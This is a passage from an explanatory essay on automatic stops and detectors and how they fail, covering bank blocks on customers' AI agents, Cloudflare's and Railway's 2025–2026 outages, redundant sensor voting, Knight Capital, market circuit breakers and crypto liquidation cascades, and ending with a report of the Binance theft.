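Whether a block is a false stop depends on why the bank imposed it. If a detector misidentified the customer's agent as a thief, the block is a false stop. If the bank refuses all outside agents, the detector worked correctly, and the dispute is about the rule. The bank should still count these blocks, in a separate column, because they make the customer's rent just as late. If it didn't count them, it could lower its false-stop count by prohibiting more things.

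A bank can give agents their own access instead of banning them or letting them use customers' passwords. In June 2026, four months before its block became public, Morgan Stanley disclosed that it was opening its platforms for employee share plans to corporate clients' agents, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. These agents retrieve data through a connection made for software, so they do not need to log in as a person. A bank could offer private customers something similar for payments, giving each agent its own credentials, a list of approved recipients and a monthly limit. The bank could then tell the agent's instructions from the customer's and stop the agent without locking the customer out.

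## When the connection itself fails

"When in doubt, stop" is a sensible rule for software that acts alone only if stopping is safe. In a chemical plant it usually is. If a faulty pressure sensor shuts the plant down, the company loses some production and nobody gets hurt. But stopping a payroll leaves employees without wages, and stopping a cloud server takes down every website that runs on it. Whether stopping is safe matters most when the detector breaks, because the systems that depend on it then have to act without a score.

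### Failing open and failing closed

When its detector breaks, a system can fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, stopping everything.

Engineers usually design a plant's safety circuit to fail closed. Instrumentation Tools' *1oo1 Voting Architecture* describes the common "de-energize-to-trip" design, in which the plant runs only while current flows through the circuit. A power cut or a broken wire therefore shuts the plant down. That is a false stop, and everyone notices it at once. A switch whose contacts have welded together is more dangerous, because the current keeps flowing however high the pressure gets. Nobody may notice the weld until the plant needs to shut down, unless somebody tests the switch first. (The vocabulary can mislead here, since an "open" electrical circuit makes the plant fail closed.)

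For payments, a rough calculation with the threshold formula shows that failing open (letting transfers through without a score) is much cheaper than refusing them. Without a score, the bank's best estimate of the probability of fraud is the base rate, which on Pix is about 0.0056%. The threshold for refusing a transfer never fell below about 2% under the Brazilian cost assumptions. Refusing a million transfers of average size would do about R$58 million of harm and prevent about R$110,000 of fraud.

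If the detector fails open, fraud would rise once criminals learned it was down, and anyone able to crash it would have a reason to do so. A bank can limit this danger by releasing small payments and holding large ones, as the imaginary bank does when it gets no score within half a second. A system that checks passwords should instead fail closed, because a single unidentified visitor could empty an account.

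### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product scores every request on whether it seems to come from a person or a program, and customers write their own rules to block requests with certain scores. On 18 November 2025 a fault in this detector took down a large part of Cloudflare's network, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

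The detector relies on a file that lists its features. A database query produced a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines so that the detector could keep up with new kinds of bots. The file normally contained about 60 features. To save time, the software reserved memory for them in advance, with a limit of 200.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see some underlying tables that had been hidden. The query that built the file did not specify a database, so it now also listed duplicate features from those tables. The file grew to more than 200 features, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025).

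Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy, the software that handles each request, to a newer one. The newer proxy was not written to handle a file that didn't fit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score means a likely bot, so customers' blocking rules turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Customers on the older proxy whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

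A zero is harder to recognize as a fault than an error page because it can pass for an ordinary score. When the detector had no information, the older proxy gave every visitor a zero, which in effect marked them all as certain bots. Designers can prevent this by using a separate value for "no score" and writing a rule for it. They can also monitor the spread of scores, since a working detector does not give every visitor the same one.

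Other Cloudflare products failed in other ways during the same outage.

| Product | What happened | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer proxy with Bot Management | Visitors saw error pages | Closed |
| Older proxy with Bot Management | All traffic scored zero | Closed, where customers blocked low scores |
| Access, which checks logins to companies' internal applications | Most new logins failed; existing sessions continued | Closed |
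| Email Security | Mail arrived, but spam detection was less accurate | Partly open |

Failing closed was right for Access. Companies lost hours of work, but nobody reached an internal application without a successful login. Failing closed was wrong for Bot Management, because most websites can tolerate a few hours of extra bots better than a few hours without visitors. The newer proxy failed closed only because its programmers had not planned for a bad file.

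### Why it looked like an attack

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors. Cloudflare did not stop distributing the bad file until 14:24. It spent most of the time in between working out what was wrong.

The symptoms were misleading. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part. The network therefore received either a good or a bad file every five minutes, so it kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time by coincidence. Some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both, and the company had recently seen a series of very large attacks in which many computers flooded a network with traffic.

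The team first tried to fix a slow storage service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 it made that service and Access bypass the newer proxy, which reduced the damage. It didn't focus on restoring an earlier version of the file until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

A wrong diagnosis is harmful because a company tightens its filters during an attack but needs to switch off a filter that is broken.

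Many customers could not do this themselves. Cloudflare's login page uses Turnstile, its own test for telling people from bots, which was also down. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach the settings where they could change their rules. After the main repair, so many people tried to log in at once that the page slowed again for most of an hour.

### What Cloudflare repaired

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers were protecting customers from a security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. As part of that work, they switched off an internal tool for testing security rules. The change reached every server within seconds and exposed a bug in the older proxy. The system that distributed the change had no gradual rollout, and Cloudflare was already reviewing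 it because of the November outage.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published two weeks later, identifies this instant distribution as common to both outages. Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees, then to free customers and then to everyone else, and automatically reversed the release if something went wrong. It had not done the same for configuration, the settings and data files that control how the software behaves.

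The plan also identifies two points where software could have contained the November fault. The code that read the file could have fallen back on checked defaults, though this would have made bot detection somewhat less accurate. When the detector crashed, the proxy could have let the traffic through.

Cloudflare completed the work in spring 2026. A machine that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the previous one, a behavior Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no usable previous version, each product fails open or closed, as its team has decided in advance, and Bot Management fails open.

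A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the effect and reverses them if traffic suffers. Cloudflare has also begun splitting services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One service that runs customers' programs has a copy just for free customers, and that copy gets each update first. Programmers must follow a common rulebook, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks it. One rule prohibits the shortcut that crashed the newer proxy.

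Gradual rollout leaves some customers without new defences for longer. In its account of the November outage, Cloudflare said it was critical to update the feature file frequently and rapidly. A month later it wrote that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. The two statements are compatible if a staged release takes minutes, since the file was up to five minutes old anyway. Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first, which exposes them to mistakes that paying customers may avoid.

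Cloudflare now expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, but the company designed the repairs with this fault in mind. The December bug was different, and the next unfamiliar fault will test the repairs better.

### Railway, 19 May 2026

Cloudflare's own detector failed, whereas Railway, a company that hosts software for other developers, was harmed by a detector at its supplier. Railway has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). It owns some servers and rents others from Amazon and Google. The Stack (2026) reports that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud.

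On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's main account as part of an automated action against many accounts. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) is Railway's description of what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 22:19 | Staff discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:20 | Stated time of the suspension |
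| 22:29 | Google restores access, but all machines there remain stopped |
| 22:35 | Services on Railway's own servers and at Amazon start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are back |
| 01:38 | Networking is back |
| 02:55 | Users can open the control panel again |
| 04:00 | Logins and the main control systems work |
| 06:14 | Stated end of the outage |

The start times are inconsistent, because staff cannot have discovered a suspension a minute before it happened, but this makes little difference. Even if the suspension began by 22:10, the order was in force for about 19 minutes of an outage that lasted about eight hours, so roughly 96% of the outage came after Google had reversed its decision.

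Railway's services did not restart by themselves when Google restored access. Staff could log in, but the disks, machines and network each needed separate recovery, and the services could not restart until the network was back. The jobs that users had queued during the outage then all tried to run at once, so staff paused them and released them gradually. Railway's systems also sent so many repeated requests to GitHub, where developers store their code, that GitHub began limiting them, which blocked some logins. The outage erased the records of which users had accepted Railway's terms of service.

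Google Cloud warns customers in its *Project suspension guidelines* that they may have to restart services by hand after a billing suspension. A project that stays suspended for nine months is marked for deletion and deleted about 30 days later, so an appeal that succeeds after that would restore an empty account.

### What triggered the suspension

Railway does not know why Google's software suspended its account, and Google had issued no public explanation when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) appeared. The closest thing to an explanation is TechRadar's report that Google Cloud had apparently seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that they might be locked out.

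This conflicts with Railway's account, in which Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. Both accounts could be partly right if Google warned some account holders but not Railway. Since Railway runs other people's programs, one of its users may have been mining, or running something that looked like mining, but that is a guess.

agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025) similarly reports that Google suspended another customer, SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites, three times without notice. Google Cloud says its policy is to notify customers of abuse and to try not to disrupt their critical work.

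Google had promised to be more careful years earlier. In 2018 it nearly deleted the account of a customer that monitored hundreds of wind turbines in eight countries, Tech Monitor reported. Google then stopped automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they paid offline, and gave other customers with a payment history five days' notice. For everyone else, it added a second human review, according to 9to5Google. These promises covered suspected fraud, so they may not have applied to a campaign against mining. An organisation that adds a safeguard to one automatic action should check whether other detectors can trigger the same action without that safeguard.

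### How the damage spread

Google's order applied to a single account, and Railway's own servers and those at Amazon kept running. They became unreachable because the system that recorded where each user's program was running was at Google. Railway's proxies used a copy of these records until it expired. They could not get a new copy, so they returned "not found" errors for programs that were still running.

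The damage then spread to Railway's users and their customers. Some developers wanted to move their data elsewhere but could not reach their backups because the control panel and the programming interface were both down.

Railway ran its control system in several separate data centres and had tested it by shutting down machines, including with live traffic. These precautions do not protect against a suspension, which stops every machine in the account wherever it is. The Stack notes that in 2024 Google deleted the entire private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, across two regions. Google's staff had left a setting blank, so the service defaulted to a fixed term and was automatically deleted when the term ended.

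Dependencies can spread a freeze through one person's accounts in the same way. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a developer, Ed Andersen, tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. He says Google froze his payments account, which stopped his advertising income, which in turn removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays its creators. An unusual purchase might reasonably trigger a fraud detector, but it is not evidence of a problem with the person's videos.

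A cap on the number of orders is not enough to prevent this. Google's action covered many accounts, so a cap might have halted it early, but Railway could still have been among the first accounts suspended. Before an automatic freeze, the organisation also needs to know what depends on the account. Google could not have listed every business that relied on Railway, but Railway's bill of $2 million a month strongly suggested that a person should review the account before it was suspended.

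### Letting several detectors vote

Plant engineers have long used several sensors that vote, to keep one broken sensor from causing a needless shutdown or preventing a necessary one. IEC (2016) is the second edition of IEC 61511-1, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the most common voting arrangements. "2oo3" means that the plant shuts down if two out of three sensors signal a shutdown.

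Suppose each detector misses 1% of dangerous events and wrongly reports danger in 1% of safe ones, and that the detectors err independently.

| Rule for stopping | Missed cases | False stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| One detector decides alone (1oo1) | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two (1oo2) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two (2oo2) | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three (2oo3) | 0.03% | 0.03% |

This example assumes two independent detectors, each with a 1% chance of missing a danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If either can stop the plant, a danger goes undetected only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a false alarm from either causes a false stop, so the probability of a false stop is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both must agree to stop the plant, the probability of missing a danger rises to 1.99% and the probability of a false stop falls to 0.01%.

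With two out of three, the vote goes wrong only if at least two detectors err together. The probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

Both kinds of error happen about a thirtieth as often as with a single detector. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, also recommends this arrangement where missed dangers and false stops both matter. It costs more because the plant must buy and maintain three sensors. Kenexis advises engineers to weigh how often sensors fail in each direction, how much safety the plant needs, and what a false stop would cost.

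The gain would be large for payments because fraud is rare. With 150 frauds per million payments, one such detector would wrongly stop about 10,000 legitimate payments, and only 1.5% of its stops would be correct. Requiring two of three independent detectors to agree would cut the wrongful stops to about 300 and raise the share of correct stops to about 33%.

The designers also have to decide how to count a detector that doesn't answer. If they count its silence as a vote to stop, either of the other two can stop a payment alone, and false stops rise to 1.99%. If they count it as a vote to release, both of the others must vote to stop the payment, and misses rise to 1.99%. This is again the choice between failing closed and failing open. If the bank doesn't make it deliberately, its programmers will make it instead, and the bank will learn what they chose during an outage.

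### When all the detectors are wrong together

These figures assume that the detectors err independently. Suppose each detector still errs 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors have a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once. The error rate under two-out-of-three voting is then about 0.12%, four times as high as before. Adding more detectors with the same weakness cannot bring it below 0.1%.

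Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues (2013) review past cases and countermeasures in *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices*, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

Shared code is one reason redundant systems fail together. Three copies of the same detector will make the same mistake about the same payment, so their agreement adds no evidence that they are right. Cloudflare had machines in hundreds of cities, but they all ran one of two proxies, and every copy of the newer one crashed for the same reason.

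Using different code does not help if the detectors share data. Cloudflare's two proxies were different programs, and the same bad file broke both. At Citigroup, the missing price feed misled the trader and also disabled a warning about the total value of the order. Three fraud detectors from different suppliers may all look up the age of the recipient's account in one database. If that database starts returning zero for every account, all three will rate every recipient as suspicious.

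Some detectors come close to independence, at least in their false alarms, as the seven in *Agentic Commerce Bench* did, but that was on a working system. Detectors that give different results for individual payments on an ordinary day can still all fail when a database they share breaks.

A bank that wants useful votes should therefore give its detectors different evidence. One might examine the customer's device, another the recipient's history and a third the pattern of amounts. The bank should also update them on different days. If a faulty update makes one detector vote to stop everything, the other two can still outvote it most of the time.

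### Old settings, small steps and practised repairs

Keeping the last settings that worked is the easiest protection in these cases. A machine that receives a new file should check it before using it, for instance by comparing its size with yesterday's, and keep the old file if the new one fails the check. It should store the old file locally, because the system that distributes files may be part of the outage.

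Somebody has to decide how long old settings can be used. A list of features for detecting bots loses accuracy slowly, so using it for another day does little harm. Railway's records of where programs were running had to expire sooner, because programs move between machines and an old record may point to the wrong machine. But when no new records are available, an old record that is usually right is better than an error page. A list of stolen passwords is a harder case, because every hour of delay leaves newly stolen passwords usable.

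Gradual rollout works best against large faults. Suppose the bank with a million payments a day tries a new version of its detector on 1% of them. That is about seven payments a minute, and the detector would normally refuse about 11 of them a day. If the new version refuses everything, the bank will see seven refusals in the first minute and can go back to the old version after a few dozen. If it only doubles the number of refusals, the bank will need about a day to see 22 instead of 11. The bank should choose the 1% at random each time, so that the same customers aren't always the ones affected by mistakes.

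Limits on scope reduce the harm from faults that get past both measures. After the complaints of November 2026, Google changed the terms of Antigravity, its AI coding tool, so that users who break the tool's rules lose access only to the tool and not to their whole Google account (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). The suspension that started the controversy would still be possible, because Google's software had mistaken a developer's account for a hijacked one. A thief with the login could use every service, which partly justifies a wider freeze. Restoring access quickly matters more in that situation, and Google is letting more users lift suspensions themselves with a code sent by text message. The developer got his account back within a day, though by then millions had seen his post and a Google employee had answered it.

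Recovery needs practice, because the tools for it can fail too. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a kill switch, a control for turning off a feature quickly. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that they had followed the standard procedure and that the switch had worked before, but they had never used it on that type of rule. The post still favours kill switches because they give engineers more ways to respond to surprises. However, an organisation should test each one on every kind of rule it might have to turn off.

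Cloudflare's engineers also lost access to some of their repair tools during the outages, because the tools were behind Cloudflare's security products. The company has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 employees practised using these backup logins.

A drill should continue until the people affected have their services back. In June 2026 Google wrongly suspended some users of Google Voice, its telephone service. It fixed this in about five hours by restoring an earlier version of the software and reinstating the accounts (Google, 2026). Restoring the software alone would have prevented new wrongful suspensions but left the suspended users without a phone line. If a bank's detector has wrongly refused 40,000 payments, the bank can't safely resend them all, because customers who have already paid by another method will pay twice. It has to ask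 each customer first, and it should write that message in advance.

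## Loops that interact, and people who exploit them

When a bank refuses a card payment, the customer often tries again. Five attempts in ten minutes look like fraud, so each retry can raise the fraud score of the next and make another refusal more likely. An automatic action changes the data that detectors receive afterwards, including detectors at other organisations, so loops that work well alone can become unstable when they interact.

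Suppose an exchange automatically sells customers' holdings when the price falls too far. Each sale pushes the price down a little, which triggers more sales. If every dollar of forced sales triggers λ dollars of further ones, and λ is below 1, an initial sale of V leads to total sales of V / (1 − λ). Garcia Seuma (2026) applies this formula to cryptocurrency crashes in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*. In the invented example below, λ is 0.1 on each exchange, but all the exchanges share one market price, so each dollar sold on any of them triggers ten cents of sales on every one.

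| Exchanges sharing the price | Further sales per dollar sold | Total after a first sale of $1 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.11 million |
| 5 | $0.50 | $2 million |
| 9 | $0.90 | $10 million |
| 10 | $1.00 | No limit |

An exchange that tested its own loop would find that forced sales grow by 11%, which is harmless. With ten such exchanges, the selling continues until other buyers step in or there is nothing left to sell.

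Trading offers the best evidence on automatic stops and their side effects, because exchanges record every order and regulators publish their investigations.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened.

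Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old routine on the router used to count the shares traded and stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using the routine in 2003 and moved the counter elsewhere in 2005, but left the routine on its servers. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once turned on the old routine. On the eighth server, that setting turned the routine on again, and it no longer had a working counter to stop it when an order was complete.

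The server received 212 small orders and kept sending new orders for each one, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass that to the router.

Knight had limits and warnings, but none that could stop the router. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. A limit for the whole firm would have to be much higher, but even a $100 million limit with an automatic stop would have halted the router after about 40 seconds.

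Knight relied on people to watch its main monitoring screen, which did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old routine. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

During the incident, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made the old routine run on those servers too, which increased the losses. Staff could have switched the router off without diagnosing the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

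The fault also distorted the prices that other traders' software received. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

### Checks before the order and a switch to stop everything

American rules already required better controls. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the whole firm, orders with a clearly unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

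A check at the last point before the exchange can catch errors from every system upstream. Knight checked orders before they reached its router but had inadequate checks on the orders the router sent out.

The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* also concludes that firms need controls to halt a malfunctioning system. The European Union has required such controls by law since January 2018. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. They must also check the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and limit how often a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

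The limit on repeated orders suits Knight's fault well, because the router repeated small orders that each looked normal. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades already made. A kill switch can also leave a transaction half finished, for instance when a firm has bought one stock but not yet sold another to balance the risk. The limits also have to be tight enough to stop erroneous orders, as Citigroup's trading error showed a decade later.

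### The halts of 24 August 2015

After a sudden crash in May 2010, American exchanges began automatically halting any covered stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), the rule halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades, and the auctions held when trading resumed worked poorly.

A replacement called "limit up, limit down" (LULD) came into use from 2013. Software sets an upper and a lower price limit around each stock's recent price, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to execute or cancel that quote. If they don't, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

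On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy led to heavy selling when the American market opened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts and attributes them all to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. But Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of just over 1,000 fund halts, about 85% of the day's total, so 1,278 is probably the total for all securities.

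The halts were partly a symptom of market conditions. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace them to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of the traders who normally offer to buy and sell. In the first minutes, the number of fund shares on offer near the current price was more than 90% below normal, according to the SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

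But the stops also had a design fault. Analysis by the exchanges, cited by the SEC, showed that most halts affected securities that had not traded in the opening auction. For these, the software used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer as its reference price. When few people are trading, that midpoint can be far from a realistic price, which makes the limits around it wrong too. The exchanges changed this rule in July 2016. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that differences in when and how exchanges responded made the disruption worse.

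Meanwhile the stop for the whole market did not trigger. It pauses all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7%. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and the shares it held fell 8%, yet the official index fell only 5.2%. The New York Stock Exchange opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The careful opening, itself a safeguard, therefore left the market-wide stop relying on old prices. Nobody knows whether a pause would have calmed the market.

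### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on Monday, 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The breaker closed the market that Monday and again on Thursday, when the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and the loss reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

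The regulator blamed the magnet effect. Investors who need cash cannot sell during a halt, so they may sell early when one seems near, and if enough of them do, they trigger it. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can increase price swings in this way. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where panic selling would appear.

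Evidence from the United States suggests the opposite. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered the American breaker four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Markets Media reports that WFE Research found traders traded less aggressively just before these halts. Afterwards, on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. WFE is the exchanges' industry association, so it has an interest in defending breakers, and four halts in one month are a small sample.

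Both findings could be right, because the breakers differ. In China the final stop came two percentage points after the first, while in the United States the second pause comes at 13%, six points after the first. A trader who has just sat through a pause has more reason to hurry if the next stop is close and lasts the rest of the day. The Chinese case alone does not prove this, since share prices might have fallen as quickly on bad news without a breaker, and there were more large falls that month after the regulator removed it.

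A bank that limits withdrawals could cause the same rush if customers learn that the limit is about to apply. It should avoid placing a mild restriction just before a severe one.

### October 2025: when falling prices triggered sales

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, causing share and cryptocurrency prices to fall. Cryptocurrency traders lost a record $19 billion of leveraged positions that day, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Exchanges' software closed these positions automatically.

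Most of the trading involved perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a price with far more money than the trader puts up. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a price will rise. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange closes the bet after a 9% fall. This is called liquidation. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. When the shortfalls are larger than its insurance fund, the exchange's last resort is autodeleveraging, which takes the money from winning traders by closing their bets too.

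All these steps depend on a price feed. Binance, the largest exchange, let traders use other tokens, including USDe, as collateral for their bets. USDe is designed to be worth about a dollar, but it fell to 65 cents on Binance, according to Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025). The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* quotes an investor, Haseeb Qureshi, who argues that Binance relied on its own prices and liquidated positions it should have left alone.

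Binance accepts that its price index gave too much weight to its own order books, according to a summary of its review by MEXC, another exchange. But it denies causing the crash. In its statement, in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), Binance says the market reached its lowest point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe price errors came after 21:36. According to the review, about 75% of the day's liquidations had already happened by then.

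The timing rules out the faulty index as the cause of the first fall, but other Binance systems may have contributed. Transfers between customers' accounts slowed from 21:18, two minutes before the low, because a database could not handle five to ten times the usual traffic. Some customers may therefore have been unable to add the collateral that would have saved their positions. Binance paid about $283 million to users harmed by the price errors, and two days later promised another $300 million to liquidated traders (Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025)).

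### How much the sales fed on themselves

In *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026), Azar and Garofano argue that the design of tokens such as USDe turned an outside shock into a self-reinforcing spiral of forced selling.

Garcia Seuma measured the feedback on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every position and forced sale, and found it weak. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half-hour. Over almost 16 hours the total reached $733 million, or 1.14 times as much, which implies that each dollar of forced sales triggered about 12 cents more. A separate estimate, based on how sales moved prices, never exceeded 20 cents.

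One reason is that Hyperliquid has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions without selling them on the market. In the worst minute, the exchange had to close $641 million of positions, and the backstop took $576 million of them. Only $64 million reached the market, where it could push prices down. Over the whole crash, the backstop took 63%.

The two accounts are compatible, because Garcia Seuma measured the feedback only within one exchange. Prices link all the exchanges, so a value of 0.12 on each of many could add up to a dangerous total. Nobody has measured the combined figure. The study covers only one crash, on an exchange whose backstop suppresses the effect, so λ may be higher elsewhere.

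The backstop did not eliminate the losses, and Hyperliquid also closed about $2.1 billion of positions by autodeleveraging within 12 minutes. Like most exchanges, it started with the traders who had the highest profit and the most borrowed money. Chitra, of the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, calculates that it took $45 million to $51.7 million more profit from them than it needed to cover the shortfall. For these traders, the closure resembled a false stop, since their own bets were sound. It could also trigger automatic liquidations on other exchanges, because a trader who held a winning bet on Hyperliquid to balance a losing one elsewhere was left with only the losing one.

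### Which price should trigger a sale?

A steadier price feed would avoid some false liquidations but miss some real falls. *When the Peg Breaks* (2026) compares two cases involving stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell to about 88 cents. The lending service Aave used a feed that followed the market, so its software sold borrowers' collateral at the low price, and the sales still left about $300,000 of unpaid debt. In March 2026 the stablecoin USR lost its value while lenders' feeds kept reporting the full price. The software liquidated nobody, and depositors lost $8.55 million.

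Averaging prices over several minutes is a compromise, but *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) points out that averages may respond too slowly in a rapid crash. Designers could match the action to the strength of the evidence. If only one exchange reports a low price, the software could stop new loans and ask borrowers for more collateral, and sell their existing collateral only when other exchanges confirm the fall.

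### Staying under the threshold and provoking stops

In the USR case, some people may have exploited the fixed price. Suppose the software values a coin at a dollar and lends 90 cents against it, but the coin trades at 80 cents. Anyone can buy a coin, borrow 90 cents against it and never repay. *When the Peg Breaks* predicts that new loans will appear only once the market price is far enough below the lending limit to cover the cost of buying the coins. The loans against USR came after its price fell below the limit, as did 95% of those against another coin, msUSD. A third coin fell only 0.66% below the limit, too little to make large trades profitable, and borrowers repaid or still backed almost all their loans. This pattern suggests that people were exploiting the fixed price, though some may have borrowed for ordinary reasons.

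In payments, the simplest way to stay under a known threshold is to split a large sum. Adding up payments to the same recipient, as with the concert tickets, and reviewing some small payments at random both help against this. If a bank randomly reviews 5% of payments under €1,000 and a fraudster sends ten payments of €900, there is a 40% chance that an analyst examines at least one. Random review works even when fraudsters know about it, because they cannot tell which payments the bank will choose.

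An attacker may also want to trigger a stop. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi* describes how someone can briefly push a price down to cause unnecessary liquidations, and argues that transaction fees above a certain level make this unprofitable. In ordinary payments, a competitor could arrange false fraud reports against a shop. The order in an earlier example froze an account after a high score and three fraud reports in two days, and three helpers could supply those reports.

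A bank can make such attacks less rewarding by limiting what it does in response to unverified reports. If three customers each dispute a €50 payment, the bank could hold that €150 and leave the rest of the shop's income alone. Before freezing the account, it should look for evidence that the competitor cannot easily produce, such as stolen money arriving from victims with no connection to each other. It should also record who made reports that proved false and give their later reports less weight.

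### The Binance theft

Thieves can also take over a tool that the organisation trusts. On 29 October 2026 they stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, according to Slashdot's summary of the company's findings, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. During the months-long intrusion, the internal AI tool helped them reach the devices of the engineers who looked after the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

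Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding" (letting AI write software with little checking). That explanation leaves out the months of deception, whereas a cybersecurity expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* points to both the fake interviews and poor security around AI tools at work.

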